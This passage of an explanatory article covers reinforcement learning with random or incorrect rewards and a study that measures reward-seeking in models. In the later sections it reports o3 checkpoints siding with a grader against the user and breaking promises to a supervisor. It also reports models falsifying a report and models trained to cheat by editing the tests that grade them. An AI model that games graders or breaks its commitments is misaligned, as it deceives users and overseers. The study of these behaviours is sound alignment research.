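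The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse with spurious ones. The effect was also weaker on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected, the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

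### A habit from before training

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to an existing behavior of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and predicted the output, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

To test whether the code was responsible, they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct by 28.6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but barely helped the others.

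Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH500. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers that are close to the right one still reinforces mostly sound reasoning, and that training may also reduce other undesirable patterns, such as repetition.

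The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate without it. Training on incorrect rewards made this model use code less often, although it made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often.

### Why would a coin toss have any effect?

When a coin toss decides the reward, GRPO is as likely to make any given answer less likely as more likely. Even if most of the model's answers are correct, this doesn't favor correct answers on average, because most of the answers that GRPO makes less likely are then correct too. Averaged over all possible coin tosses, the basic update is zero.

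Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a rule that limits each update. GRPO stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before this happens, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The rule therefore leaves more room for tokens the model already tends to write. Without clipping, runs improved or got worse by chance.

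Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blame the algorithm, but they doubt that random rewards reliably help. In their experiments, simpler methods left accuracy about the same, while GRPO and PPO could raise or lower it considerably. On a simple choice task with no language model, GRPO came to favour options that were likely at the start, but a basic policy-gradient method did not.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off. They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100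 steps without clipping, before its training collapsed.

Another proposed explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of a model's G answers are correct, proper rewards give the correct answers a total push of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards lose all of this push on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if a model gets eight right and only 1.75 if a stronger model gets fourteen right.

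But the average loss equals the original push, so random rewards leave an average push of zero for both strong and weak models. The stronger model loses less because its original push was smaller. The formula is symmetric, so a model with only two correct answers out of sixteen also loses 1.75. This can help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less in training, but not why they rise.

### Memory or ability?

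The gains on old problems could also come from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable improvement, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model. They also found that the starting score on MATH500 understated the base model's ability because of a chat format it had never learned. Some of the apparent gain came from training undoing this effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu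 raise a similar concern about the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that after training on spurious rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the answers but lower probability to the questions. This suggested that it was recalling answers instead of working them out. They traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 and found that later layers adapted the result.

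Memory can't account for everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. The study compared two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its general training and one after 5 billion more tokens of more focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers. The researchers assigned random rewards to both sets and trained each version on each set, 16 times per combination.

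| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The two rows in each pair have identical answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the network that learned from them. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, but never went above 23% without that instruction.

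The averages are much lower than the best results, which may explain why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable improvement. Unlike the average gains, the best results also depend on information about correctness that the rewards lacked, because someone has to check the answers to know which run was best.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. According to most of the explanations, the outcome depends heavily on what the model could do before training. *Mirage or Method?* treats this as the main factor and measures it by how often the original model solves a problem at least once in several attempts.

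### Reading a reward from its effects

After training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate and wrote Python in 95.6% of its answers. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the training had rewarded correct answers or code. A reward for incorrect answers is just as hard to identify from its effects, since it made one model write more code and another write less.

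A better way to isolate the effect of a reward's content is to train copies of the same model on different rewards and compare them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. On the fresh arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped, so most of the gain came from the rewards being correct. A comparison on MATH500 alone would therefore understate what the correct reward taught.

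These results support part of Turner's argument. When a fair coin toss decides the reward, every policy earns an average of 0.5 per answer, so the model could not have increased its reward by learning what its grader rewarded. Its behaviour changed anyway. Han's maze experiments also support this part of the argument, since supervised training without rewards produced largely the same internal directions. But neither result rules out a model learning to pursue a reward that does follow a pattern, particularly if the model knows that a grader exists.

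### Models that know about their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied models of this kind. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. An agent can therefore get high rewards without being a reward-seeker, as the litter robot does.

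They worked mainly with unreleased checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run that trained its capabilities without any safety training. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint identified the conflict and did not follow the user's request. Across the tests of reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42% of cases.

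A model can act on a belief without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings from Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The second finding is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention.

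### Teaching opposite beliefs

A direct test would change only what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may disbelieve it or realise they are being tested. In one example, a model chose what the user preferred because it reasoned that the graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a claim as fact. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

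They started with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotes and starts using them, it might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like them too. To separate these explanations, the documents give the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotes and users want single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. The difference between the copies shows whose side the model takes:

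gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the feature) − logit(rate when the other authority wants it)

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader.

The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws about code. Each set of beliefs about an authority came from roughly 4,600 documents, and the researchers gave the two sides equal amounts of text.

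To check the method, researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing copy favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the extra training hadn't fully reversed the original model's lean in that direction.

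### Promises that depend on the grader

The researchers applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using 36 separately trained copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pair of authorities. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on two of the four main sets.

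A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. To complete a coding task, the model needed a tool that it could unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that leadership wants the task completed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

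| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it anyway. A separate task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

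The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate of about 87% before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they all discussed honesty and promises. The documents therefore affect behaviour in ways unrelated to the grader, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

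### Models trained to exploit a grader

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests that graded them. If cheating had given the models a general tendency to please graders, they should also follow a grader's coding style preferences, even though the documents never mentioned cheating.

Højmark and colleagues measured how often the models built lists with a compact expression instead of a loop. The difference in favour of the grader, averaged over the three rival authorities, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. The difference also increased in most of the other tests, but not when Kimi K2.5 had to make and keep a promise.

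A narrow habit of editing test files can't easily explain this, since choosing a type of list doesn't involve editing tests. Turner's account could still explain how the tendency arose. Each successful cheat earned a reward, so training would have strengthened whatever computation produced it. In a model that can reason about graders, that computation may include a representation of what the grader rewards. The model can then come to pursue reward through the same process that gave the litter robot a rule about litter.

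### Using reward or wanting it

The test measures whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but not why. A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding updates that would change that goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both cases.

A third possibility, close to de Font-Reaulx's, is that a model treats the grader's preferences as evidence of what counts as a good answer in the task. This is less likely because the documents describe users or leadership as wanting the opposite. But a model could still regard the grader as the best authority on what its task requires, as a student might follow an examiner's marking scheme without thinking it describes good writing.

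A grader with a known fault could help separate these explanations. Suppose the documents described a bug that gives full marks to any program containing the word "banana", and said that everyone involved regards this as a mistake. A model that uses the grader as evidence should ignore the bug, while one that wants high marks should add the word. If the documents also said that the scores would be deleted unread and never affect training, a model that wants high marks only to avoid being changed would have no reason to add the word, but one that wants them for their own sake still would.

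The size of the effect is also uncertain. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The method compares the grader with particular rivals, so a larger gap could mean that the model gives less weight to leadership, more weight to the grader, or both. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks, so a small gap might reflect only that failure. The researchers also took each measurement on a copy of the model with extra training, and they did not broadly check how else the copy may differ from the original.
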